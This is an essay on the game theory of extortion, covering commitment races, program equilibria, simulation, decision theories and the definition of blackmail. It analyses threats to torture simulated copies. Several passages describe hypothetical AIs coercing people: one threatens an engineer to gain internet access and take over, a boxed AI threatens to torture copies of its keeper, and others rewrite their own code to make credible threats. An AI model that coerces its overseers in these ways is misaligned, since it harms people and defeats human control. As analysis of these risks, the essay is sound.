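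The cut-offs at 1 are rules of thumb. If a threatener were sure that 95 percent of targets would concede, it could gain by threatening to torture a thousand copies, even though its *r*₁ would be only 0.1.

Baumann does not settle how large a threat an extortionist would choose, but suspects that it would not always be the largest possible. A simple calculation supports him. If targets' estimates of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, doubling the number of copies doubles the number tortured after each failure but halves the number of failures. The threatener can then expect to torture the same number of copies while more targets give in, so it would always want more copies. But if one target in ten refuses whatever its estimate, each extra copy adds to the torture the threatener must carry out when these targets refuse, and it does best with about 42 copies. If half of all targets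 refuse regardless, it does best with about 14. The threats are then smaller, but more of them fail, and the average number of copies tortured per threat rises from about six to about eight.

### What the target has to believe

Favourable payoffs do not ensure that the threatener gets its money without torturing anyone. Several other things have to go right:

- The target must lose more from the torture than from paying.
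- It must believe that the copies exist, or soon will, and that they can suffer.
- It must believe that the threatener will go through with the torture.
- It must expect payment to end the matter.
- It must not expect a queue of other threateners to follow.

If the threatener has bound itself and the target refuses for lack of any of these, the copies suffer.

The threatener may misjudge how much the target cares about the copies. A target that gives each copy only a tenth of the weight the threatener expected will refuse to give in to a threat against ten of them, even though it believes everything the threatener has told it. The target could have said beforehand how little it cared, but a target that cared a great deal would have said the same thing, so the threatener had reason to ignore it.

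A threatener can prove that the copies exist more easily than it can prove that they are conscious. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A threatener that really has a scan of the target could let the target question a running copy about memories the target has never shared. If the threatener refuses such a test when it could easily allow it, it is probably bluffing. But the copy's answers would not settle whether it was conscious.

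Refusing leads to real suffering only if several uncertain conditions all hold, so the target has to multiply their probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the threatener can make faithful copies, a 60 percent chance that such copies would be conscious and a 50 percent chance that the threatener would carry out the torture. Each is at least as likely as not, but the chance of all three is 18 percent. That is just below the 20 percent threshold, so the target refuses. With twelve copies instead of ten, the threshold would be about 17 percent and the target would give in.

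Bluffers make real torture more likely. A bluffer can send the same demand without making any copies, and targets who cannot tell bluffers from serious threateners have to judge every threat by the average chance that it is serious. Once more than four in five threateners are bluffing, every target should refuse a threat against ten copies, and the serious threateners then carry out theirs.

The target also needs to see the threatener's commitment. If no one can read the threatener, it may fail to convince anyone even when it is fully committed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and so predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and leave the target alone, or the target might see that the threatener had committed itself and give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution to this case. When only one agent can predict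 the other, the predictable agent may have the advantage, because its opponent can verify its commitments.

In another of Baumann's cases, the harm would come long after the demand. An AI that needs internet access to take over the world tells an engineer, Bob, to connect it. It threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over by other means. Bob might reasonably doubt the threat, because the AI would no longer have a reason to harm him once it had taken over.

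### Will payment end the matter?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling notes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy those who comply. In extortion, a target who doubts that promise should require a more credible threat before conceding. Suppose the target thinks the threatener will torture the copies with probability *p* after a refusal and *m* after payment. Refusing then has an expected loss of 50*p*, and conceding has an expected loss of 10 + 50*m*, so the target should concede only if *p* exceeds *m* by more than 20 percentage points. If *p* is 90 percent and *m* is 75 percent, the target should refuse.

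A threatener that only wants resources has no reason to torture anyone after being paid, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. It is more likely to make a new demand, because it now knows that the target pays. If the chance of another demand after each payment is *k*, a target that always pays expects to lose 10/(1 − *k*) in total. When *k* is 80 percent, this equals the 50 it would lose from torture. If *k* is higher, the target would do better to refuse at the start and accept the torture, provided that no further threats followed.

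The threatener could promise to delete the copies, and even delete them while the target watches, but it would struggle to prove that it had kept no others. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would like to promise not to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. The prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, to give the kidnapper something to hold over him. It is hard to think of an equivalent for the threatener.

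The threatener may have trouble checking whether the target has complied. A payment of 10 units is easy to count, but a target told to stop opposing the threatener's plans might pretend to comply and secretly sabotage them. Baumann notes that this possibility makes threats less attractive. It also endangers a target that does comply, because the threatener may blame it for a setback it did not cause and start the torture.

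### Reputation, rivals and several targets

Even a threatener that has not bound itself may carry out its threat to impress onlookers. Torturing the ten copies costs it 1, which is worthwhile if it makes one later target more than ten percentage points likelier to pay 10. With ten later targets, an increase of just over one point for each is enough. Under backward induction, the threatener dropped the matter because the example had no later targets. Schelling makes the same point about bargaining in general, where the advantage goes to the side that can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it.

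A threatener gains a reputation for following through only if onlookers learn what it demanded and what it did after the refusal. Simulated torture takes place inside a machine, so a threatener might skip the torture and publish a faked recording. If onlookers can't tell the difference, real torture adds nothing to its reputation, but the threatener has a reason to torture the copies if onlookers insist on proof.

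Carrying out threats can also damage a threatener's reputation. According to Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it makes others less willing to cooperate and rules out future trade with the target. Mafia members may gain authority by carrying out threats, and school bullies may gain status, but Baumann expects the effects to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he is not confident about this. A threatener would gain most from carrying out threats if it had little trade to lose and many targets still to threaten.

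The target's reputation also matters, because giving in encourages others to threaten it. Suppose that conceding loses the target 10 now and another 15 through the further threats it attracts, and that the target considers the torture as bad as losing 50. Conceding then loses it 25 in total, so it should concede only if it thinks the torture is more than 50 percent likely to follow a refusal.

Several threateners may also compete for the same resources, in what Baumann calls a "threat auction". Suppose the target has only 10 units to give, and two threateners each demand all of them. The first threatens to torture ten copies, and its rival threatens to torture twenty. If the target gives the units to the rival, it loses them and another 50, or 5 per copy, when the first threatener tortures its ten copies. If it refuses both, it loses 150. It should therefore give in to the rival, even though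 ten copies still suffer. If the first threatener had expected competition, it might have threatened to torture thirty.

Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would not work very well, because a target facing many threats has more reason to adopt a general policy of refusing. In the figures for a single auction, however, the target loses less by giving in to the highest bidder than by refusing everyone. So his argument depends on later threateners learning of the refusal and staying away.

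A threatener can run into similar trouble if it threatens several targets at once. Suppose that ten targets all care about the same ten copies, and the threatener will torture the copies unless every target pays it 1 unit. Each target would lose 50 if the copies were tortured, far more than the 1 unit demanded. But even if each is 95 percent likely to pay, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten pay is only about 60 percent. Otherwise, the copies are tortured even though most of the targets have paid. The threatener could accept fewer payments, but then each target would have a reason to withhold its own and hope that the others paid.

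## Does committing in advance to refuse prevent the threat?

The threatener can succeed by binding itself before the target decides, but the target can try to bind itself first. Suppose the target puts its resources under the control of a program that nobody can override and that never gives them to anyone who threatens torture. If the threatener sees this before it has bound itself, it would gain nothing by making a threat and then dropping it, and it would lose 1 by carrying it out, so it leaves the target alone and no copy suffers.

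If the threatener binds itself first and the target sees this, the target pays, as before. If each side binds itself without seeing what the other has done, the target's program never pays and the threatener's program tortures unless it is paid, so the threat is carried out. The target loses 50, the threatener loses 1, and ten copies suffer.

The target may still have time to commit to refusing after hearing the demand, as long as the threatener has not yet committed to carrying out the threat. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a robber who threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber watches him take it, knows what it does, and realizes that threats are now pointless. This works because nothing commits the robber to killing anyone. But while the drug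 lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

### When neither side can see the other

Now suppose that the two sides each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. The threatener either does nothing or sends a demand and commits to carrying out the torture if the target refuses. The target either commits to refusing or stays free to decide when a demand arrives, and if it stays free, it will give in. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

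| | Target binds itself to refuse | Target stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener does nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener binds itself and makes the demand | −1, −50 | +10, −10 |

If no demand comes, the target gets 0 whether or not it has bound itself to refuse. If a demand comes, it loses 50 if it has bound itself and only 10 if it has not. Game theorists call binding itself a weakly dominated option because it is never better than staying free and is sometimes worse.

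The game still has a peaceful Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. The threatener does nothing because it expects a refusal, and the target loses nothing by being committed to refusing because it never receives a demand. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if there is even a small chance of a demand being made by mistake, the target does better by dropping its commitment, which gives the threatener a reason to make threats. In another equilibrium, the threatener makes the demand and the target gives in. That equilibrium is sturdy because either side would lose by changing its own choice alone.

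A commitment to refuse therefore protects the target only if the threatener sees or predicts it. Suppose the threatener has probability *v* of seeing a target's commitment, and makes its threat unless it sees one. A target that commits expects to lose 50(1 − *v*), while one that doesn't loses 10, so committing is better for the target only if *v* is above 80 percent.

A threatener that can't tell whether a particular target is committed to refusing may still know how often targets refuse. If more than ten in eleven do, making threats leaves it worse off on average, so it has reason to stop. But one target's hidden commitment hardly changes the overall refusal rate. That target bears the whole risk of losing 50, while most of the benefit goes to other targets.

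### Commitment races

Each side gains by committing first, so each has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. His concern is with "consequentialists", agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even malicious ones. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

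The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the other agent learns of it before choosing, and so gives way to it, regardless of when it was made. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace. A threatener that bound itself last year has no advantage over a target that bound itself this morning without knowing about the threatener's commitment. This creates a perverse reason to commit before thinking, because an agent that works out what its rival is likely to do may discover a commitment to which its best response is to surrender, and it might have been better off not knowing.

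All the agents would gain if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing slightly before the others. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that both resolve to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into war.

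The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose there are 10 units to divide, and one AI can use all of them while the other can use only 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 6.7 for one and 3.3 for the other. If each has bound itself to the standard that favours it, their claims add up to about 11.7 units, more than the 10 available, even though neither set out to extort anything. A target that hastily binds itself to refuse extortion runs the same risk, because it also binds itself to its current idea of what extortion is.

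In the running example, the threatener risks less than the target by committing hastily. If the threatener commits without knowing whether the target has already committed to refuse, and it has, the threatener loses 1, while the target loses 40 more than it would have lost by giving in. The race to commit would be more even if torture took more resources.

People make threats fairly rarely. Kokotajlo argues that advanced AIs might make them more often, because a software agent can bind itself by altering its code, which no human can do. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is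 a big one.

### Conditional and revisable commitments

The target might try to fix this by committing to refuse unless the threatener had bound itself before it could have known about the target's policy. Refusing such a threatener deters nothing, while giving in saves the target 40 units and spares the copies their suffering. But a threatener that learns of this exception has a reason to bind itself early and avoid finding out about anyone's policy. If the target makes an exception for every threat it can no longer deter, it again gives threateners a reason to threaten it. Choosing the right exceptions also takes thought, during which the target may learn about the very threats for which it would want to make an exception.

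One reply to Kokotajlo's post is that sensible agents would not be drawn into the race, because they would refuse unfair demands with a calculated probability. In the ultimatum game, the standard example, one player proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to a greedy demand, however early, therefore gains the proposer nothing against such a responder.

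In the running example, this method requires the target to keep the threatener's expected gain at or below zero, which is what the threatener would get by doing nothing. The target can therefore give in at most one time in eleven. If a threatener committed itself to the threat anyway, the target would expect to lose about 46 instead of 50. The copies would still suffer in ten cases out of eleven, because the threatener loses so little by torturing them.

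Critics of this reply say it assumes the threatener will adjust to the target. A threatener could instead try to make the target adjust, by punishing it for having too strict an idea of fairness. If each side expects the other to adjust, they clash. It is an open question whether advanced agents would all settle on the same idea of fairness, and they would have to make early commitments before they could compare their ideas.

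Another proposal is a compulsory delay during which no commitment is binding. When it ends, each agent either confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others choose. This would prevent some accidents, such as two agents binding themselves on the same day without knowing about each other's commitment. But the agents might then race to settle how they will choose at the end of the delay. A threatener that expects to win by committing first also has no reason to accept the delay.

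Agents could instead commit only to a procedure. They might promise to agree on a description of the facts when they meet and then apply a standard bargaining solution to it, with room for revision if the other side has a good reason to object. An agent could also put off thinking about what hostile rivals may have committed to until it has found a bargaining policy it trusts. These ideas could help two agents that both want to avoid a fight. They offer less protection against a threatener that wants the target's resources and is willing to say whatever counts as a good reason. The threatener will also try to influence whoever judges that reason.

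A target can refuse to open any message from a stranger, much as a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold so as not to see that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. The threatener gains nothing from a demand that nobody reads, so it will not send one if it knows about the rule. Like other commitments, this one must be visible to work, and it also shuts out offers of trade. The threatener can avoid looking too, by setting up a program that sends demands without checking whether the recipients have bound themselves to refuse.

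A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally relied on a similar idea, that an agent can resist a rival's influence by committing itself before it simulates the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post still makes the narrower claim that if both sides race to commit and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. This would help two AIs that together claim 11.7 units when only 10 are available. It is less clear that it would help a target of extortion that has committed to giving nothing when the threatener insists on its full demand.

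### Agents that can read each other

If a commitment to refuse works only when the other side can see it, perfect visibility might protect the target. Game theorists study this possibility with a model in which each player submits a program to decide for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

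Such programs can help in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program that cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with it makes betrayal unprofitable. In extortion, one side's gain is the other's loss unless the torture goes ahead, so the programs have no outcome like mutual cooperation to agree on.

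*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two outcomes for agents that read each other's source code, and both are program equilibria. In one, the target's program always refuses, and the threatener's program makes a threat only if it can see that the target would pay. In the other, the threatener's program threatens everyone and always follows through, and the target's program pays anyone who is certain to follow through. If the program that always refuses meets the one that always follows through, the copies suffer, even though each program can read the other's code.

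A general result called a folk theorem explains why so many outcomes are possible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as showing that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could secure for itself whatever the other did. In the running example, the threatener can secure 0 by doing nothing. The target can't secure anything better than −10, because the threatener may make its threat whatever the target does. Anything between no threat and full payment is therefore possible, and so are some outcomes with torture. For example, if the threatener makes its threat half the time and the target refuses a fifth of those threats, the threatener expects +3.9 and the target expects −9, which is better for each than what it could secure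 for itself.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers agents that can jointly simulate their own situation, including the simulations they would run inside it. This is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Repeated games can have many equilibria, so the equivalence does not determine who would yield to a threat. According to the paper, joint simulation should benefit everyone in most cases, because each player would have to choose to take part. A threatener that could do better by acting alone would probably not take part.

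It is also difficult to read a program well enough to rely on it. No general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, and comparing programs line by line fails when one has been trivially rewritten. Neural networks are harder still, since they consist of millions of numbers that another agent can't easily interpret. Lin and colleagues try to avoid this problem by writing each agent's policy as ordinary code and having a large language model interpret it approximately. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the players want to be understood. A threatener may not want to be understood, and a target can't safely rely on an approximate reading when a mistake could lose it 50.

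*Factors of extortion scenarios* noted that when only one side can read the other, the side that reads may be worse off. If only the target can read, the threatener can't see the target's commitment to refuse, so the commitment deters nothing. If only the threatener can read, the target can visibly commit to refusing, but this helps only a target that is able to bind itself. If the threatener sees that the target will probably give in, it has more reason to make the threat.

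### Paying to simulate the target

A threatener that can simulate its target may choose not to. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice, and then picks the best response. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated.

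In their main example, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI invest it. If the company is honest, the two sides share a profit of $50,000. If not, the company takes everything. The saver expects to be robbed, so she declines. When she can pay $7,000 to have a programmer simulate the AI, there is also an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking. The company then cheats only 7 percent of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any they had before, except in some games with ties.

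In other games, simulation does harm. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a successful business, in which one would protect her share with a password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she never joins and both miss out on the profits. This is theft rather than extortion, but the cause is the same: one player can find out exactly where the other is vulnerable. Kovařík and colleagues also show that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is computationally hard, so there is no quick way to tell in general which kind of game one is in.

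Being able to simulate the other player can also leave the simulator worse off, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In the commitment game, the simulator originally gets 2 and the other player gets 1. The other player would rather make a different move, because the simulator's best response would then give the simulator 1 and the other player 2. That move is worthwhile only if the simulator sees it and responds. Free simulation therefore creates an additional equilibrium that is worse for the simulator. If someone paid the simulator to simulate, it would always do so, and the other player would in effect move first.

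The threatener is in much the same position. Suppose the simultaneous game gives it a third option, which is to simulate the target, at a loss of 0.1, and make its threat only if the target would pay. Refusal is then no longer weakly dominated, because when the threatener simulates first, a target that would refuse loses nothing, while one that would pay loses 10. But refusing is the better choice only if the threatener is more than four times as likely to simulate first as to threaten without simulating, which is the 80 percent threshold again.

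The threatener doesn't need to look that often. There is still an equilibrium in which it never looks, always threatens and gets its 10 units. The peaceful equilibrium also remains, but the target must now refuse at least 99 percent of the time, because looking costs so little that even a rare willingness to pay would be worth searching for. In a third equilibrium, the threatener looks four times out of five and otherwise threatens without looking, and the target refuses one time in ten. The copies then suffer in 2 percent of encounters, and the target loses 10 units on average, the same as if it always paid. The equilibria with threats disappear only if somebody pays the threatener to look. Kovařík and colleagues likewise say that in threat games generally, subsidizing simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator.

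Simulation can also make unprofitable threats profitable. Suppose that only 5 percent of targets would pay. Threatening all of them blindly would lose 0.45 per target on average, so a threatener would leave everyone alone. If it can simulate each target for 0.1, it can find the few that would pay, threaten only those and gain 0.4 per target. Nobody's copies suffer, unless the simulations used for prediction are detailed enough to feel fear. But the targets that would pay are no longer protected by the others' refusals.

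These results assume that the simulator sees the outcome of the target's random choices as well as its policy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption, and simulation then no longer helps in the basic trust game. The saver sees only the chance that the company will cheat. She can't recover the money she paid for the simulation, and the company can exploit this by choosing a higher chance of cheating. Simulation can still help in games where she has a good alternative, such as trusting the company with part of her money. Hidden randomness is less of a problem for a target of extortion. A threatener that sees a chance of refusal above ten in eleven expects to lose by threatening, however the random choice would have turned out.

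Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulator never carries out a threat it would by then rather drop, so a threatener has to be modelled as committing to the threat in advance. They point out that the simulated party might supply fake source code, change its code after sharing it, or notice that it is in a simulation. A target that could notice would refuse in the simulation and keep the option of giving in in reality. A threatener that suspected this would have no reason to trust the simulated refusal.

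### How the defence can still fail

A target that has committed openly and early to refusing can still be threatened by someone who isn't paying attention. In a case that Parfit calls Your Fatal Threat, two people share a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other avoids becoming his slave by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If both act as they are disposed to, the other man ignores the threat and the bomb kills them both.

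The bomber had a strong reason to remember whom he was dealing with, but a threatener that tortures copies loses only 1 by forgetting, so it has little reason to check carefully. It can also reasonably ignore a mere announcement, since any target could make one. In response, the target can offer evidence that is hard to fake, such as letting outsiders inspect the program that controls its resources. If the threatener ignores the evidence, it loses 1, the target loses 50, and the copies suffer even though they had no say in either side's policy.

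The defence also fails against threateners that bound themselves too early to be deterred. Suppose that one threatener in ten has done so, while the other nine look first and threaten only targets that would give in. A target that stays free always gives in and loses 10, whichever kind it meets. A target bound to refuse loses 50 in one encounter out of ten, or 5 on average, so the target does better to bind itself as long as fewer than one threatener in five has already done so. But binding is worse for the copies. None of them suffer if the target stays free, whereas if it binds itself, ten suffer in one encounter out of ten, an average of one per encounter.

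Whether the target should adopt this policy depends on how much a copy's suffering matters. The policy saves more than it loses at a weight of 5 per copy, but at any weight above 10 it loses more than it saves, and the target is protecting its resources at the copies' expense. A target that gives its copies too little weight will therefore adopt the policy too readily, and the copies, rather than the target, will suffer if it fails. A target that fears it may itself be a copy has more reason to be careful.

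A commitment may also fail to last. A government's next leader may repeal the policy, a later version may replace the AI that made the commitment, or the target may find a way out when threatened. Parfit adds to the island story that a rescue party has just landed, so the man who ignores threats would soon be free if he gave up the coconut. He would now be better off without his disposition, and Parfit argues that it would be irrational of him to keep it if he could lose it. A threatener that expects a target to reason like this can wait for such a moment before making its demand.

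This can matter even when the commitment is fairly strong. If the target has a 10 percent chance of giving in, the threatener expects to gain 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1, or 0.1, so making the threat is still slightly better than not making it. The target expects to lose 46, more than four times what it would have lost by giving in, and the copies suffer nine times out of ten. A target that commits firmly enough to refuse nearly every time, but not firmly enough to deter the threat, leaves both itself and the copies worse off than if it had made no commitment.

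## Can an agent rationally refuse without having committed beforehand?

Suppose the target has made no commitment. The threatener has already handed its computers to a program that nobody can stop, the demand for 10 units has arrived, and the target believes all of it. The target will lose 10 by conceding and 50 by refusing, so it seems it should concede. Some decision theorists nevertheless hold that a rational agent would refuse, and that an agent known to reason this way would seldom receive such a demand.

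### What the decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, so it also counts what the act indicates about things it can't affect. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box, but only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million.

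*Roko's basilisk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, claims that problems like this are everywhere in human dealings, and describes two theories meant to handle them better. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, under which two agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if both follow the theory and both know it. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. A policy here specifies a response to everything the agent might observe.

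Yudkowsky later replaced timeless decision theory with functional decision theory, which he set out with Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that would give the best results if it were produced everywhere the function is computed. If a threatener predicts the target's choice by computing the same function, that choice also determines the prediction.

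To see how the theories differ on threats, suppose the threatener predicts targets' answers almost perfectly. It sends each target a sealed envelope, which contains a demand if it expects the target to give in and a blank sheet otherwise. The target can choose its answer before or after opening the envelope.

| Theory | Envelope still sealed | Demand already read |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Concede | Concede |
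| Evidential | Refuse | Concede |
| Functional | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless | Refuse | Refuse |

The causal theorist plans to concede because the contents of the envelope are already fixed. If the sheet is blank, the plan loses nothing, and if it isn't, conceding saves 40. The evidential theorist has a reason to decide to refuse while the envelope is sealed, because that decision suggests that the sheet is blank. That reason disappears once the target has read the demand. The other two theories recommend whichever answer to a demand would be best as a policy, and reading the demand doesn't change which answer that is.

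### How a policy of refusal stops the threat

Before sending a demand, the threatener predicts how the target would respond. It sends the demand if it expects the target to pay. If it expects a refusal, it sends nothing, just as it would if the target had visibly committed to refusing. The target is therefore choosing between a policy of paying, which loses 10, and a policy of refusing, which loses nothing. The loss of 50 doesn't enter the comparison, because a threatener that predicts correctly never inflicts it.

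A target that has made no commitment can still deter a threat if the threatener knows how it reasons well enough to predict that it will refuse. Suppose the threatener predicts any target correctly with probability *a*. A target that refuses is threatened only when the threatener wrongly expects it to give in, so its expected loss is 50(1 − *a*). A committed target runs a similar risk if the threatener may fail to see its commitment. A target that gives in has an expected loss of only 10*a*, because a threatener that wrongly expects it to refuse sends no demand. Refusing is therefore the better policy if *a* is above five-sixths, or about 83 percent.

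It still seems odd to refuse in order to prevent a threat that has already arrived, but this can make sense because the threatener may predict the target by simulating it. The agent reading the demand could be that simulation, in which case its refusal causes the threatener to leave the original alone. This self-locating uncertainty gives a causal decision theorist a reason to refuse, but not necessarily a sufficient one. Refusing saves the original 10 if the agent is the simulation and loses an extra 40 if it is the original, so a causal theorist would need to be more than 80 percent sure of being the simulation. Functional decision theory doesn't depend on these odds, because it treats the simulation's answer and the original's answer as one choice.

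In 2010, LessWrong users were discussing a puzzle in which a boxed AI threatens to torture copies of its keeper. One user worried that any AI that cared about people could be extorted in this way by AIs that didn't. Another replied that an agent should obviously ignore all blackmail but respond to offers of trade that would benefit both sides. He added that he wasn't sure how to derive this answer, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

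Yudkowsky and Soares later derived it for a special case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to get the money. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse to pay, so she never starts the program.

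The result in this case depends mostly on the assumptions that the blackmailer would not go ahead anyway and that the offer is clearly blackmail. Even with these assumptions, applying the theory requires working out what would follow if a function gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Nobody has a general method for answering such questions. One proponent has since said that he and his colleagues never published a paper on the nature of extortion partly because it contained so many unsolved problems.

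### The objection that the threat has already arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In it he imagines a person with a secret that would ruin him, who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks the person should obviously pay. Even if people who refuse don't get blackmailed, this person is already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to be.

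The example is less damaging to functional decision theory than it looks, because the theory would also recommend paying in any realistic version of it. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, then by the calculation above, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mispredicts people less than about one time in a million, and no human blackmailer is that accurate. The theory recommends refusing only when prediction is close to perfect, and then almost nobody who would refuse is blackmailed. Intuitions about what the victim should do are probably less reliable in such cases.

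Causal decision theorists may still be right. They can agree that it is better to be someone who refuses, yet deny that this makes the refusal rational. The man who drugged himself in Parfit's robbery was better off insane, but his behavior was still irrational. Although functional decision theory does not refute this view, causal decision theory does not explain why an agent should want a standard of rationality that it would make sacrifices to escape.

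The threatener cares only whether the target will give in, not which side is right about the word "rational". So a designer who accepted causal decision theory, and who expected threateners to study the design, would still have a reason to build an agent that refuses.

### What counts as extortion?

An agent that ignores extortion but accepts trade must distinguish the two, and the usual test compares the offer with a baseline, the world in which no demand was made. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* asks why this baseline should matter to an agent deciding what to do, since that world is no longer possible once the demand has arrived. But without a baseline, not blowing up someone's car would count as a gift, just as giving him a car would.

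The post's hypothesis is that "blackmail" may be how it feels when a mind concludes, by processes it doesn't understand, that it shouldn't cooperate, and isn't a property of the decision problem. If so, the advice to ignore blackmail relies on intuition to recognize it. That may be good enough for people, who have the intuition, but it doesn't help anyone who has to write the rule for a machine.

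Stuart Armstrong has tried several times to define extortion. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, he describes the encounter as the same sequence of moves as in the running example. A demand is extortion if carrying out the threat behind it would leave the victim worse off than the default. A threat alone isn't enough, since both sides in any trade negotiation keep threatening to walk away. In the running example, torture leaves the target at −50, against a default of 0, so the demand is extortion.

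Armstrong points out that this has nothing to do with fairness. Someone can extort fair treatment, and many of the boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion on some choices of default. He thinks real cases are hard to classify mainly because people disagree about the default, which often comes from norms. He also thinks it matters more that everyone knows the default than that it is exactly right, because people can adjust to a default they know. This is reasonable for people who live under the same laws, but two agents that have never met may have no shared default to adjust to.

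His example in *Semi-open thread: blackmail* shows how even a contract can leave the default unspecified. One agent agrees to make another a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the buyer prefers black. If the maker asks for extra money not to paint the car green, is the default a black car, a green car, or a car of no particular colour? Most people would say black, since both sides expected that.

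One way to reach this answer is to ask what the maker would do if the buyer were a rock, unable to respond to anything. He would use black paint and save £149, so the green paint is there only to extract money. A threatener facing a rock wouldn't simulate anyone either. The test is hard to apply, though, because an agent that doesn't respond to incentives still behaves in some way, and whoever specifies that behavior chooses the baseline. If the rock is a customer who pays £200 whatever happens, the test gives a different answer.

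The test also gives some repellent answers. Suppose a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if the child's father gives him $1,000. Under the test, his demand is extortion if he would have rescued the child of someone with no money, but an offer of trade that the father should accept if the man would have walked on. That may be the right advice for the father, but it means he should pay only the more callous man.

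### Threateners that refusal does not deter

A threatener could exploit this by changing its own tastes. Suppose it alters itself to enjoy torturing the ten copies, so that it gains 1 from doing so instead of losing 1. It would now torture them even if no one could give it anything to stop, and its offer to stop in return for 10 units passes the test for trade. Refusing would not deter it, because it would still gain from the torture.

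The usual answer depends on how the threatener came to enjoy cruelty. If it acquired the taste to win concessions for restraining it, the target should treat the change itself as the threat and refuse, but if the taste evolved without that aim, the target should give in. The same reasoning applies to a threatener that builds a second agent that sincerely loves torture and sends it to negotiate. During the 2010 discussion, someone noted that this inquiry has no natural end, because the threatener might have decided a billion years ago to start enjoying something that would be useful for blackmail.

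In practice, the target may know nothing about the threatener's history, and some cases are intermediate. If cruel agents prosper because others make concessions to get them to stop, cruelty will spread even though no agent chose it as a strategy. Conceding to such an agent rewards the process that made it cruel, just as conceding to a deliberate extortionist would.

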